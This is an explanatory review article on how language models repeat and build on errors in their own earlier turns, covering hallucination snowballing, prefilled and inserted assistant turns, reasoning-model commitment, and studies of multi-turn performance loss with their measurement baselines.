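# Error snowballing and consistency pressure from earlier assistant turns

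## How an earlier answer becomes part of the next prompt

Each time a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a message, its input includes its own earlier messages in the conversation. If one of those messages contains a mistake, the model often repeats it or builds on it, even where it would have answered correctly in a new conversation. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1859, the year digging began. The canal actually opened in 1869. When the user asks for details, the model describes a grand ceremony in November 1859 with the French empress Eugénie as guest of honour. The user then asks for the year again in a new conversation, which doesn't contain the wrong answer, and the model answers 1869.

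### Tokens and generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks one token using these probabilities, usually with some randomness, appends it to the sequence and runs the model on the longer sequence. Researchers call this procedure autoregressive generation, because each output becomes part of the next input.

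The procedure has no step for deletion. A model that has written "1859" can go on to write "sorry, that should be 1869", but "1859" stays in the sequence, and every later probability depends on it. Some decoding methods keep several candidate continuations and discard the weaker ones, which can remove a bad opening before the user sees it. Ordinary generation follows a single continuation and can only add to it.

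### One sequence with markers for the speakers

The network receives a conversation as one continuous sequence, although the user sees separate messages. Developers store a chat as a list in which each message has a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, turns this list into tokens. It usually adds control tokens, which mark where a message starts or ends and who is speaking. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, stresses that a chat model continues a sequence, like other models of its type. The markers are a matter of convention, and the guide compares two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different ones. One puts markers around the user's messages and none in front of the assistant's, while the other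 puts a role marker before every message.

After the second question in the Suez example, the sequence contains, in order, a user marker and the question about the year, an assistant marker and the sentence with 1859, a user marker and the request for details, and a marker that opens a new assistant message. Hugging Face warns that without that last marker, some models may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The same network can write either side of the conversation, and the last marker makes it more likely to write the assistant's.

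The model normally receives the whole conversation history with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to the company's Claude models as stateless, meaning that the program sends the full conversation again at each turn. OpenAI says the same of its text generation requests. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that a program need send only the newest message, but the earlier turns remain part of the prompt. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input when a developer links a request to a previous response by its identifier. Anthropic's *Context windows* likewise explains that each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. Most current Claude models can take in a million tokens at once, so a mistake can stay in the prompt for a very long time.

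The model therefore has little evidence of who wrote what, only the role markers and the wording of the text. It keeps no separate memory from the earlier turn of having written the sentence about 1859.

### Fresh answers and inserted turns

A fresh answer is the one a model gives to a question in a new conversation. A history-conditioned answer is the one it gives when the prompt also contains earlier turns, including its own. The first comes from p(answer | question) and the second from p(answer | history, question). Most of the research on this subject compares the two in some form.

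A single correct fresh answer proves little, because generation usually involves chance. The model in the example might say 1859 in a third of all new conversations, and the user might have been lucky the second time. Researchers therefore ask the question many times or read the probabilities directly. Accuracy and recall also tend to fall as the context grows, which Anthropic calls context rot, so a history-conditioned answer may be worse merely because the prompt is longer.

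Because the developer's program supplies the history, it can include assistant messages that the model never wrote. Anthropic states that earlier assistant turns need not come from Claude. An inserted turn is text that a user, developer or experimenter places in the assistant's role. Inserted turns are the standard tool of this research because they let an experimenter choose the mistake and show the same one to every model. "Assistant turn" therefore means any message marked as the model's, whoever wrote it.

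A prefill is text inserted at the start of a model's reply for the model to continue. In an example from Anthropic, the user asks for the Latin word for ant and gives three options. The program starts the reply with "The answer is (" and lets the model add one token, "C". Prefilling is useful for controlling format, and it lets an experimenter make a model start from a wrong answer. It has become harder to use on commercial systems. Anthropic's *Thinking* notes that Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject a prefilled final message, although they still accept complete assistant messages earlier in the history. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, don't have this restriction.

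### Reasoning before the answer

A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. In a thinking mode, the model writes these steps in a separate block before the visible reply. Anthropic says Claude uses this block to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. In the Suez case, a model might first write 1859, then note that digging began that year, and give 1869 in its reply. The wrong year would still be in the sequence, but with a correction next to it, and the user would never have received it as an answer.

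According to Hugging Face, prefilling the visible reply of a reasoning model closes the reasoning block before generation begins, so the model cannot think first. An experiment that prefills a mistake this way measures how the model handles the mistake without one of its chances to catch it.

By default, recent Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the history, whereas older ones drop it when the user sends a new message. An older model therefore sees its earlier conclusion without the reasoning behind it or any doubts it wrote down along the way. Unlike ordinary assistant text, each thinking block carries an encrypted signature, which Anthropic uses to verify that Claude produced it. On the newest models, if an earlier message is changed, the server may refuse a request that sends back the thinking written after it.

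### Log-odds, the residual stream and linear probes

Many effects in this field are shifts in probability that may or may not change the answer, and researchers often express them as log-odds. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 80 percent and "No" 20 percent, the odds are 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Zero means an even split, and a negative value favours "No". Log-odds are more useful than percentages near the extremes because a rise from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles the odds, just as a rise from 50 to 67 percent does.

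Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, uses log-odds to measure how one answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models. The experiment puts a question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserts "Yes" or "No" as the assistant's reply, and then asks a different question about the same thing, for instance whether chess is physically demanding. Writing ℓ for the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question, the effect is

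ℓ(after an inserted "Yes") − ℓ(after an inserted "No").

A positive value means that the first answer shifts the second in the same direction. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token.

Inside the network, each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. A mechanism called attention lets later positions use the lists at earlier ones, which is how the "Yes" about chess as a sport can affect a judgment several messages later.

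A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these internal numbers, or activations. Researchers collect activations from many examples, label each one (say, as a correct or a wrong step), and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new examples, the information can be read from the activations, but a probe cannot show whether the network uses it. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a small, preliminary experiment on one open-weight model, earlier work with probes had established that activations can encode an answer before the chain of thought begins.

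### Repeating, inventing and slipping

A model that has a mistake of its own in view can go wrong in several ways, and they call for different tests.

The model can repeat the claim, giving 1859 again when asked a second time when the canal opened. The earlier answer may not be the cause, since a model with the wrong year stored in its parameters will give it in every conversation. Consistency pressure is the shift that an earlier turn causes in a later answer towards agreement with that turn, measured against a control without the turn's content. Armstrong's pairs of questions extend the idea from the same claim to related ones, without requiring the model to make up any new fact.

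The ceremony of 1859 goes further, because it gives the user a second false statement that exists only to fit the first. This is error snowballing only if the model can recognise the added claim as false when asked about it separately. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that models often could. If the model also placed Eugénie at Suez in 1859 in a fresh conversation, the story would be another gap in its knowledge.

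Mistakes may also make a model less reliable in general. For example, after the exchange about Suez, it might become more likely to get an unrelated sum wrong. Pressure to stay consistent wouldn't explain that error, because the sum has nothing to do with the canal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this effect self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and test for it with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each word. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. An early slip would normally make all the later totals wrong, even if every later addition were correct, so the experimenters score only whether the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

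Sinha and colleagues then wrote the history themselves, with a chosen share of wrong totals in the assistant turns, and measured accuracy on a fixed later turn. When the history was entirely correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Accuracy did decline in that case, and it declined further as the share of errors in the history grew. Recent models in thinking mode did not show the further decline. Scoring each update separately keeps inherited errors out of the result, whereas a simple count of wrong final answers would include them.

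### Ownership or presence

In each of these cases the earlier text has to be in the prompt, but its effect could have more than one cause. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's replies influence what follows or merely record the interaction. They neutralise the earlier assistant messages by replacing them with the word "Acknowledged", then replay the user's messages and have the model write its final reply again. If the result changes, the earlier replies influenced it. The method cannot show whether the same sentences would have had the same influence in a user's message or a quoted document.

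The central question is whether an earlier answer influences the model because it is the model's own or because it is in the prompt. If ownership matters, the model treats text in the assistant's role as a position it has taken, and the same words should have less influence under another speaker's name. If only presence matters, the network continues whatever text is in the prompt in a way that fits, so changing the name should make little difference. Role-swap tests address this directly by showing the same text once as the assistant's and once as someone else's. *Pigeonholing* (2026) likewise exposes models to errors in both assistant and user turns.

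A model's "own" output can mean words the model generated or words that only carry the assistant's marker. Armstrong describes a pressure that comes from the model's own output, but the experiment supplies both the "Yes" and the "No", and a model answering freely would not have given both to the same question. Any pull from these inserted answers therefore cannot depend on the model having generated them. It could still come from the assistant's marker or simply from the answer's presence in the prompt, and the experiment does not separate the two because the marker precedes the answer in both conversations.

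If a model repeats a mistake because the earlier text is labeled as its own, a developer could get a less biased check by presenting the draft as someone else's. If the mistake influences the model simply by being in the prompt, the developer has to remove the mistaken text and lose whatever was useful in it.

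## Errors that grow within a single reply

In the Suez example, the wrong year appears in one message and the invented ceremony in the next. Both can also occur in a single message, because each token a model writes becomes input for the tokens after it. Zhang and colleagues studied this case in 2023 and named it hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

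### Three sets of yes-or-no questions

Zhang and colleagues needed questions that a model would often get wrong and then justify with a claim that could be checked, so they wrote three sets of 500 questions. Questions in the first set ask whether a number is prime, and the numbers are all random primes between 1,000 and 20,000. Those in the second ask whether any US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college, for combinations where no such senator exists. Each question in the third lists twelve one-way flights between cities with names like "City F" and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, when no such series exists.

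The correct answer is therefore always "Yes" in the prime set and always "No" in the other two. A wrong answer requires a particular kind of false claim. A model that answers that a number isn't prime has to give factors for it, and a model that answers that the route exists has to include a flight that isn't on the list.

The experiment tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Both almost always answered before explaining, with "Yes" or "No" as the first token in 98.4 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 95.7 percent of GPT-4's. ChatGPT got 60 percent of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83 percent wrong, and a justification followed every wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new session.

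For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In fact 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it isn't. The model could have rejected the factorisation, but it had already written "No", and justifying that answer required factors.

The check didn't catch every false claim. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a senator from North Carolina who had studied at Dartmouth College, and in the new session it said he had graduated from Dartmouth, though he never attended. Zhang and colleagues didn't count such cases as snowballing.

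| Question set | Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims recognised in a new session | Wrong answers with a step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 | 2 |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 | 37 |
| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 | 0 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 | 0 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 | 139 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 | 21 |

On average ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of its false claims and GPT-4 87 percent. These averages give each set equal weight, and ChatGPT's conceals a wide spread. It recognised 97 percent of the nonexistent flights, where the list of real flights was in the prompt for the check as well, but only 37 percent of the false factorisations. Most of its errors about primes could therefore be plain ignorance. (The paper gives ChatGPT's rate for senators as 68.6 percent, but 98 out of 153 is 64 percent, which would bring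 the average down to 66.)

The fixed answers also limit what can be concluded from the results. A model that called every number composite would get the whole prime set wrong, however well it did on a mixed list. The check has the opposite problem. The right reply to a question such as "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is always "No", so a model that tended to reply "No" would seem to recognise its mistakes. ChatGPT clearly had no such tendency with factors, but GPT-4's 93 percent on the same questions is harder to interpret without a set of true factors for comparison.

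### The single-forward-pass argument

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing when the model states its answer before its reasoning and the problem takes too many sequential steps to solve in one forward pass. A forward pass is one run through the network's layers that produces the probabilities for one token.

The network uses the same number of layers for an easy question and a hard one. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of an earlier one has to happen in a later layer. Working out where a traveller can get to takes a chain of these dependent calculations, since the second flight depends on where the first one landed. If the chain is longer than the layers allow, the network has to output "Yes" or "No" before it has finished. Writing the steps down removes this limit, because each new token brings another forward pass that can use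 the earlier tokens.

The formal version relies on a theorem by William Merrill, one of the paper's authors, and Ashish Sabharwal that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one generation step. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the circuit can widen as the input grows. According to Zhang and colleagues, graph connectivity (the flight problem) and primality testing are outside this class unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

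The theorem explains less of the experiment than it may seem to. It relies on unproven conjectures and concerns inputs of unlimited size, and Zhang and colleagues note that it applies only above a certain level of difficulty. A large network could have memorised the about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover the senator questions, which require recall more than a long chain of steps, yet GPT-4 got 87 percent of them wrong.

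A lack of computation also cannot explain why the models gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, and GPT-4 was wrong far more often. Something else must have biased the first token, perhaps a learned association between the wording of a question and its usual answer. The source of the wrong first token may not matter much for snowballing, because once "No" is in the sequence, the explanation has to fit it or contradict it, and the models rarely contradicted it.

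### Step-by-step prompts, temperature and beam search

If answering too early causes the errors, asking for the reasoning first should reduce them. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and the average error rate fell from 60 to 9 percent for ChatGPT and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the cause, but the prompt both delays the answer and gives the model more computation, and either could explain the improvement.

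According to the abstract of the later version, snowballing "doesn't disappear" under this kind of prompt, but it became much rarer. GPT-4 made only 58 mistakes in 1,500 questions, and it could recognise the false claim behind 95 percent of them. Its snowballed errors therefore fell from 1,086 to 55. Those that remained began inside the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left City E when there were only two, invented a flight to City C as the third, and then planned its route through City C. When asked separately, it could tell that the flight didn't exist.

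In the 2024 conference version, Zhang and colleagues added an open model, Llama-2-70B-chat, whose average error rate stayed at 67 percent with the step-by-step prompt. They also made harder questions by combining three of the old ones, as in "Are any of the following numbers not prime", followed by three numbers. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 still got 60 percent of these wrong and GPT-4 57 percent. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had gone back to committing to an answer early. The printed example of a prime question contains an error, since 2171 is 13 × 167, but this can hardly explain the failures on all three sets.

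Changing how the software picks tokens made little difference. The main experiment used a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures make it pick less probable tokens more often. GPT-4's error rate was 83 percent at zero and 82 percent at 0.9. Top-k and nucleus sampling, two other common methods, restrict the choice to the more probable tokens. Zhang and colleagues argued, without testing it, that this could only make an immediate verdict more likely.

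Beam search, which follows several continuations at once, did not change the average error rate of Llama-2-70B-chat when run with ten continuations. Errors fell from 50 to 35 percent on questions about primes but rose from 53 to 73 percent on questions about senators. A likely reason is that the search favours text that is probable as a whole, and a wrong answer with a fluent defence can be very probable. Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples of backtracking, in which a mistake is followed by an acknowledgement and a correction.

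### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

The checks in a new session separate two kinds of mistake that look the same to a reader. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) systematically distinguishes them, using HK⁻ for errors where the model lacks the answer and HK⁺ for errors on questions it can answer correctly under a similar prompt.

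The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times, once at temperature zero and five times with some randomness. If the correct answer never appeared, they attributed the failure to ignorance. If it appeared all six times, they treated the model as having the knowledge and asked again under an altered prompt. They excluded questions with mixed results, so the study covers only questions that a model answered correctly every time or not at all.

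Under the altered prompts, the models got between 4 and 24 percent of the known questions wrong. The highest rates came from a prompt that opened with three unrelated questions and false answers to them, for instance that the element with the symbol H is helium. Simhi and colleagues call this the snowballing setting, but it differs from the 2023 experiment because the new question doesn't depend on the false answers and the model isn't justifying an earlier claim. The setting is closer to self-conditioning, except that the models did not write the false answers themselves.

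Even a harmless prompt made models get some questions wrong that they could answer. When the prompt only asked for factual and precise answers and gave an example, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, after correctly placing it in the Indian Ocean before. For Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the error rate was 4 percent with this prompt and 16 percent with the false answers, so the false answers probably caused most of the errors in the 16 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the rates were 12 and 16 percent. A correct fresh answer followed by a wrong one is therefore weak evidence of snowballing unless a control shows how often the answer changes anyway.

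Errors a model makes despite knowing the answer need different remedies from errors caused by ignorance. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction before the prompt to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and setting, but at most about 3 percent of the errors from ignorance. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer. When the model has the fact, changing the context can be enough.

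### Early answers in reasoning models

Since 2023, developers have trained models to reason at length by default before they reply, as earlier models did when given the step-by-step prompt. These newer models could be tested on the original questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests in March 2024 with updated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which answered 89 and 76 percent of the questions wrongly, respectively. GPT-4 now called 494 of the 500 primes composite, and it recognised 93 percent of its false claims across the three sets. The recognition rate for GPT-3.5 is uncertain because the paper gives its number of senator errors as 371 in one table and 471 in another.

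*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a large hallucination benchmark, reused the three sets on 14 models, none more recent than GPT-4 and Llama 3. Its prompt for primes tells the model to respond with yes or no first, which forces an early commitment. It scores the verdict and does not repeat the check in a new session, so its results do not separate errors caused by ignorance from those caused by snowballing. There seems to be no published rerun on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer evidence comes from other tests, mostly run on small open models and reported in preprints.

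Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 80 billion parameters, for a direct answer and then for an answer with full reasoning. They counted how many of the wrong direct answers were the same after full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 14 fields, 26 percent were the same for the smaller model and 32 percent for the larger. On DetectBench, which tests whether a model can find implicit clues in a text, the figure was about 35 percent for both. On MuSR, which asks questions about short narratives, it was 62 percent for the smaller model and 59 percent for the larger.

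Most wrong answers on two of the three sets therefore changed, though not necessarily to the right one. The rates at which wrong answers recurred are also hard to compare, because the chance of picking the same wrong option twice depends on the number of options, and the study gives no chance baseline for this test. The samples are small. The 62 percent on MuSR represents 52 of the 84 questions that the smaller model first got wrong. More importantly, the description of the test leaves unclear whether the direct answer was still in the prompt during the reasoning. If it was, it may have influenced the result, but if the two answers came from separate conversations, the model just made the same mistake twice.

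Another result in the same preprint suggests that the model doesn't simply favor its first answer. Shen and Yao took cases where the 8-billion-parameter model's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final one, and had the model choose between the two without telling it which was which. It chose the final answer at least 95 percent of the time, and almost never chose the earlier answer when only that one was right.

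*Committed Before Reasoning* tested Qwen3-8B on a single question, in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Across five system prompts, with thinking on or off, the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Nine of those 10 came from thinking mode, so thinking did help in a few runs. At first thinking seemed to help much more, but a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off many replies before they reached an answer. With a limit of 4,096, most of the apparent improvement disappeared.

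The author also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle read "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68 percent), compared with 17 percent of readings on unrelated prompts. It did so in five of the six runs that ended with "drive". The author stresses that this part is preliminary, and the oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how its question was worded. The behavioural result is solid for this model and question, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. In thinking mode, the model had no earlier verdict to read when it began to reason, so its preference for walking must have come from the question and its training.

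*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked when the answer becomes fixed by measuring the probability of each answer after every reasoning step in several model families. The models typically made a series of passing guesses and then moved sharply to one stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left that answer's probability unchanged. Stopping once the answer had stabilized shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, so the remaining text was mostly redundant, whether the answer was right or wrong.

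*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) reports that in 33.8 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on multiple-choice questions about images, the wrong option already led by the middle of the reasoning and stayed ahead until the end. In the other two thirds, the model settled on its answer later. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested commitment by cutting a model's reasoning at various points and generating new continuations from each cut. On search problems with several valid solutions, the cut typically had to come 40 to 80 percent of the way through the reasoning before nine in ten continuations reached the original answer. The share of continuations reaching that answer rose by 11 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model, when the model first tried out part of a solution. These results show when a model settles on one of several valid answers, but they don't explain why it sticks with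 a mistake.

Reasoning before answering has removed much of the 2023 failure, in which a single token determined the answer and the rest of the reply justified it. A model can still settle on a wrong answer partway through its reasoning, or favor one from the start. The model's own earlier text could be the cause only in the first case, and most of these studies observe the answer without altering that text. Replacing an early step and letting the model continue would show how much of the persistence comes from the earlier text.

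## Measuring the effect of earlier assistant turns

Between turns, such a replacement is easy to make, because the experimenter supplies the history. An experimenter can ask the same questions with and without an earlier answer in the prompt and compare the errors. The effect of the earlier answer is the error rate with it in view minus the error rate without it, on the same items. If hᵢ is the share of wrong replies to question i with the earlier answer in the prompt, and fᵢ is the share without it, the effect over n questions is

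(1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose a model gets 30 percent of a set of questions wrong in new conversations, and 42 percent wrong when the prompt already contains a wrong answer to each. The earlier answers then add 12 percentage points to the error rate. The difference can also be negative, which would mean the earlier answers prevented errors.

The measured effect of an earlier wrong answer depends on what replaces it in the comparison. The experimenter can leave out the whole exchange, substitute a neutral phrase or insert the correct answer. A correct answer may itself help the model. If it lowered the comparison error rate from 30 to 22 percent, wrong answers that produce a 42 percent error rate would seem to add 20 percentage points instead of 12.

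### The redraw baseline

Because answers vary by chance, a change of answer doesn't show that a model has reconsidered. Suppose a model can answer a question with A, which is correct, or B. In 1,000 new conversations it answers A 800 times and B 200 times, and the experimenter then repeats the question in each one. If the first answer had no effect on the second, the model would again answer A 80 percent of the time. It would switch to A in 160 of the 200 conversations that began with B, and would appear to have corrected 80 percent of its mistakes.

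This 80 percent is the redraw baseline, the rate at which the model would switch to a different answer if its first answer had no influence on the second. Only a lower rate shows consistency pressure. A higher rate would mean that something in the conversation pushed the model away from B, perhaps the repeated question, since asking again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. The next table compares a model whose history has no effect on its answers with one that is biased towards its first answer.

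| First answer | Conversations | Second answer is B, history ignored | Second answer is B, with consistency pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (wrong) | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| A (correct) | 800 | 160 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

In the last column, the model switches away from B only 40 percent of the time, so its error rate with B in view is 60 percent instead of 20, an effect of 40 points. With A in view, its error rate is 10 percent, so a correct first answer prevents errors. The total number of errors is the same in both columns because the model keeps its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. An average over all conversations would therefore show no effect, even though the first answer strongly influences the second.

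At a temperature of zero, a model would ideally give the same answer every time, so there would be no chance variation to use as a baseline. The experimenter then has to insert a different answer and see whether the model keeps it. This also gives every question a wrong answer, including questions the model rarely misses.

### Difficulty, length, position and the user's messages

Wrong answers come mostly from hard questions, and a model is likely to miss a hard question again whether or not it sees its first attempt. Suppose a model misses one question 10 percent of the time and another 90 percent of the time. After 100 conversations on each, it has given 100 wrong answers, 90 of them to the hard question. If the experimenter asks the same question again after each mistake, a model that ignores its history will be wrong about 82 times. An error rate of 82 percent looks like a strong effect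 of history when compared with the model's average of 50 percent. Calculating the baseline separately for each question, as the formula does, avoids this error.

An earlier answer also makes the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy whatever the answer contains. Researchers can control for this by replacing the answer with neutral text of the same length. They can also use an equally long history without mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues did, or change only one token, as Armstrong did.

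The position of the mistake also matters, because a model may use a recent message more than one from the middle of a long conversation. A question may also be harder for the model at the sixth turn than at the first. Experimenters can separate these two effects by keeping the number of turns constant and varying where the mistake appears.

User messages are harder to control because they often respond to what the assistant wrote. If the user in the Suez example asks who attended the opening in 1859, the wrong year is also in the user's message, and removing the assistant's answer no longer removes the mistake. Messages written in advance can avoid this if they make sense after either a right or a wrong answer. Researchers can also replay recorded user messages, as Li and colleagues did, though some may refer to an answer that is no longer there. Replays that include objections need a further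 control, because an objection can itself change the answer.

### Instructions given in pieces

Much of the recent work on this subject starts from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which was named an Outstanding Paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers split each task's complete instructions across several user messages, but they did not isolate the effect of the assistant's earlier answers.

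One task is a word problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. In the divided version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the production rate, the target and the melting rate. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user and decides which detail to give next. The conversation ends when the model under test answers correctly or the user runs out of details.

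Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions. The models wrote Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solved arithmetic problems, captioned tables and summarised sets of documents. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the details of an instruction came one at a time, and performance dropped by an average of 39 percent.

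That figure is relative to each model's score with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93 to 46 percent on database queries and from 92 to 71 percent on arithmetic. The paper's introduction also describes a fall of 25 points, from 90 to 65 percent. This is hard to reconcile with its results, in which no model averaged more than 78 percent across the six tasks, even with complete instructions.

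The new wording wasn't the main cause of the drop. When the models received the reworded details together in one list, they kept 95 percent of their original performance. The number of messages also seems to have mattered little. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the drop appeared as soon as the experimenters split an instruction in two, and splitting it further made no major difference to reliability.

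Most of the drop came from inconsistency between runs. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. A gap of around 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at temperature zero, which in practice doesn't make current models fully deterministic. One different token in an early message can change everything that follows, so a single pair of conversations with different outcomes is weak evidence of what caused the difference.

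According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop had shrunk to 33 percent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

### Why the drop has several possible causes

An early answer could cause such failures. For example, a model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60 might answer three hours. If the user then adds that 8 snowballs melt every hour, the model might calculate that 24 melt in three hours and add 72 minutes to replace them. The correct answer is five hours, because snowballs also melt during those 72 minutes. A model that received all the facts at once would be more likely to start with the net rate of 12 an hour.

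Laban and colleagues concluded that models guess at missing details, propose solutions too early and then rely too much on those solutions. On programming and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged a score of 31 when the model first attempted a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when it waited until the last fifth. But the researchers did not assign models to answer early or late, so the difference may have other causes. Models may answer early on the kinds of problems they tend to misunderstand, and later attempts also draw on more of the facts.

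The divided version differs from the complete version in several ways, any of which could lower the score. The model has to combine facts from several messages, reply before it has all of them, deal with a longer prompt, and read its own earlier replies.

Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of the history. At the end of the conversation, the user repeated every detail in a single message. GPT-4o then scored 77 percent across four of the tasks, up from 59 percent without the repetition but below the 91 percent it reached when the same list was the first and only message. Missing or scattered information can't explain the remaining 14 points, because the final message contained everything the model needed. The earlier replies could explain the gap, but so could the length of the conversation or the final message's statement that the model's previous solutions were incorrect, which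 a fresh prompt would not include.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute much of the problem to the simulated user. When the model makes a wrong assumption, the user usually just supplies the next detail, which the model may treat as approval. Guessing is also a reasonable strategy for a model that is rewarded in training for helpful replies and often penalised for evasive ones. On this view, the same early answer would do less harm if the user objected to it, as many real users would.

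To close the gap, Liu and colleagues had another model, a "mediator", rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction before the assistant answered. Performance recovered substantially, but the assistant worked from the rewritten instruction without its earlier replies, so the recovery fits either explanation. Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because the relative loss was about the same for all the models. They put this loss at about 60 percent, but in the original results 60 percent is roughly the share of performance the models kept.

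### Replaying conversations without the earlier replies

Li and colleagues used the same six kinds of task but changed only the assistant's messages. They first ran the divided conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Then they neutralised the assistant's replies and replayed each conversation. This gave 2,973 pairs in which a grader could score both versions.

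Removing the content of the earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain of 0.027 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But it recovered only about a seventh of the loss from dividing the instructions, which averaged about 0.19 and ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The rest of the loss must come mainly from other features of the divided conversations, or from cases where removing a harmful reply also removed something useful.

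Results varied widely by model and task. Four models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on programming. Programming scores probably fell because the earlier replies contained usable code, and without it the model had to rewrite the whole program from requirements scattered over several messages.

To test whether the gain came from shortening the prompt, Li and colleagues selected 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and task, and repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations with usable results, the single word raised the average score by 0.069 and the longer version raised it by 0.068. Length therefore explains little or none of the gain in this group. Both figures are higher than 0.027 because they come from a different, much smaller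 set of conversations. The confidence interval for the single word in this set runs from 0.024 to 0.115.

The control matches the number of strings separated by spaces, which isn't quite the number of tokens the model processes. A long row of "Acknowledged" is also an odd thing for an assistant to have written, which may have its own effects. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) instead used passages from Wikipedia and random pieces of code as filler. In one case, GPT-5.2 commented on the filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies".

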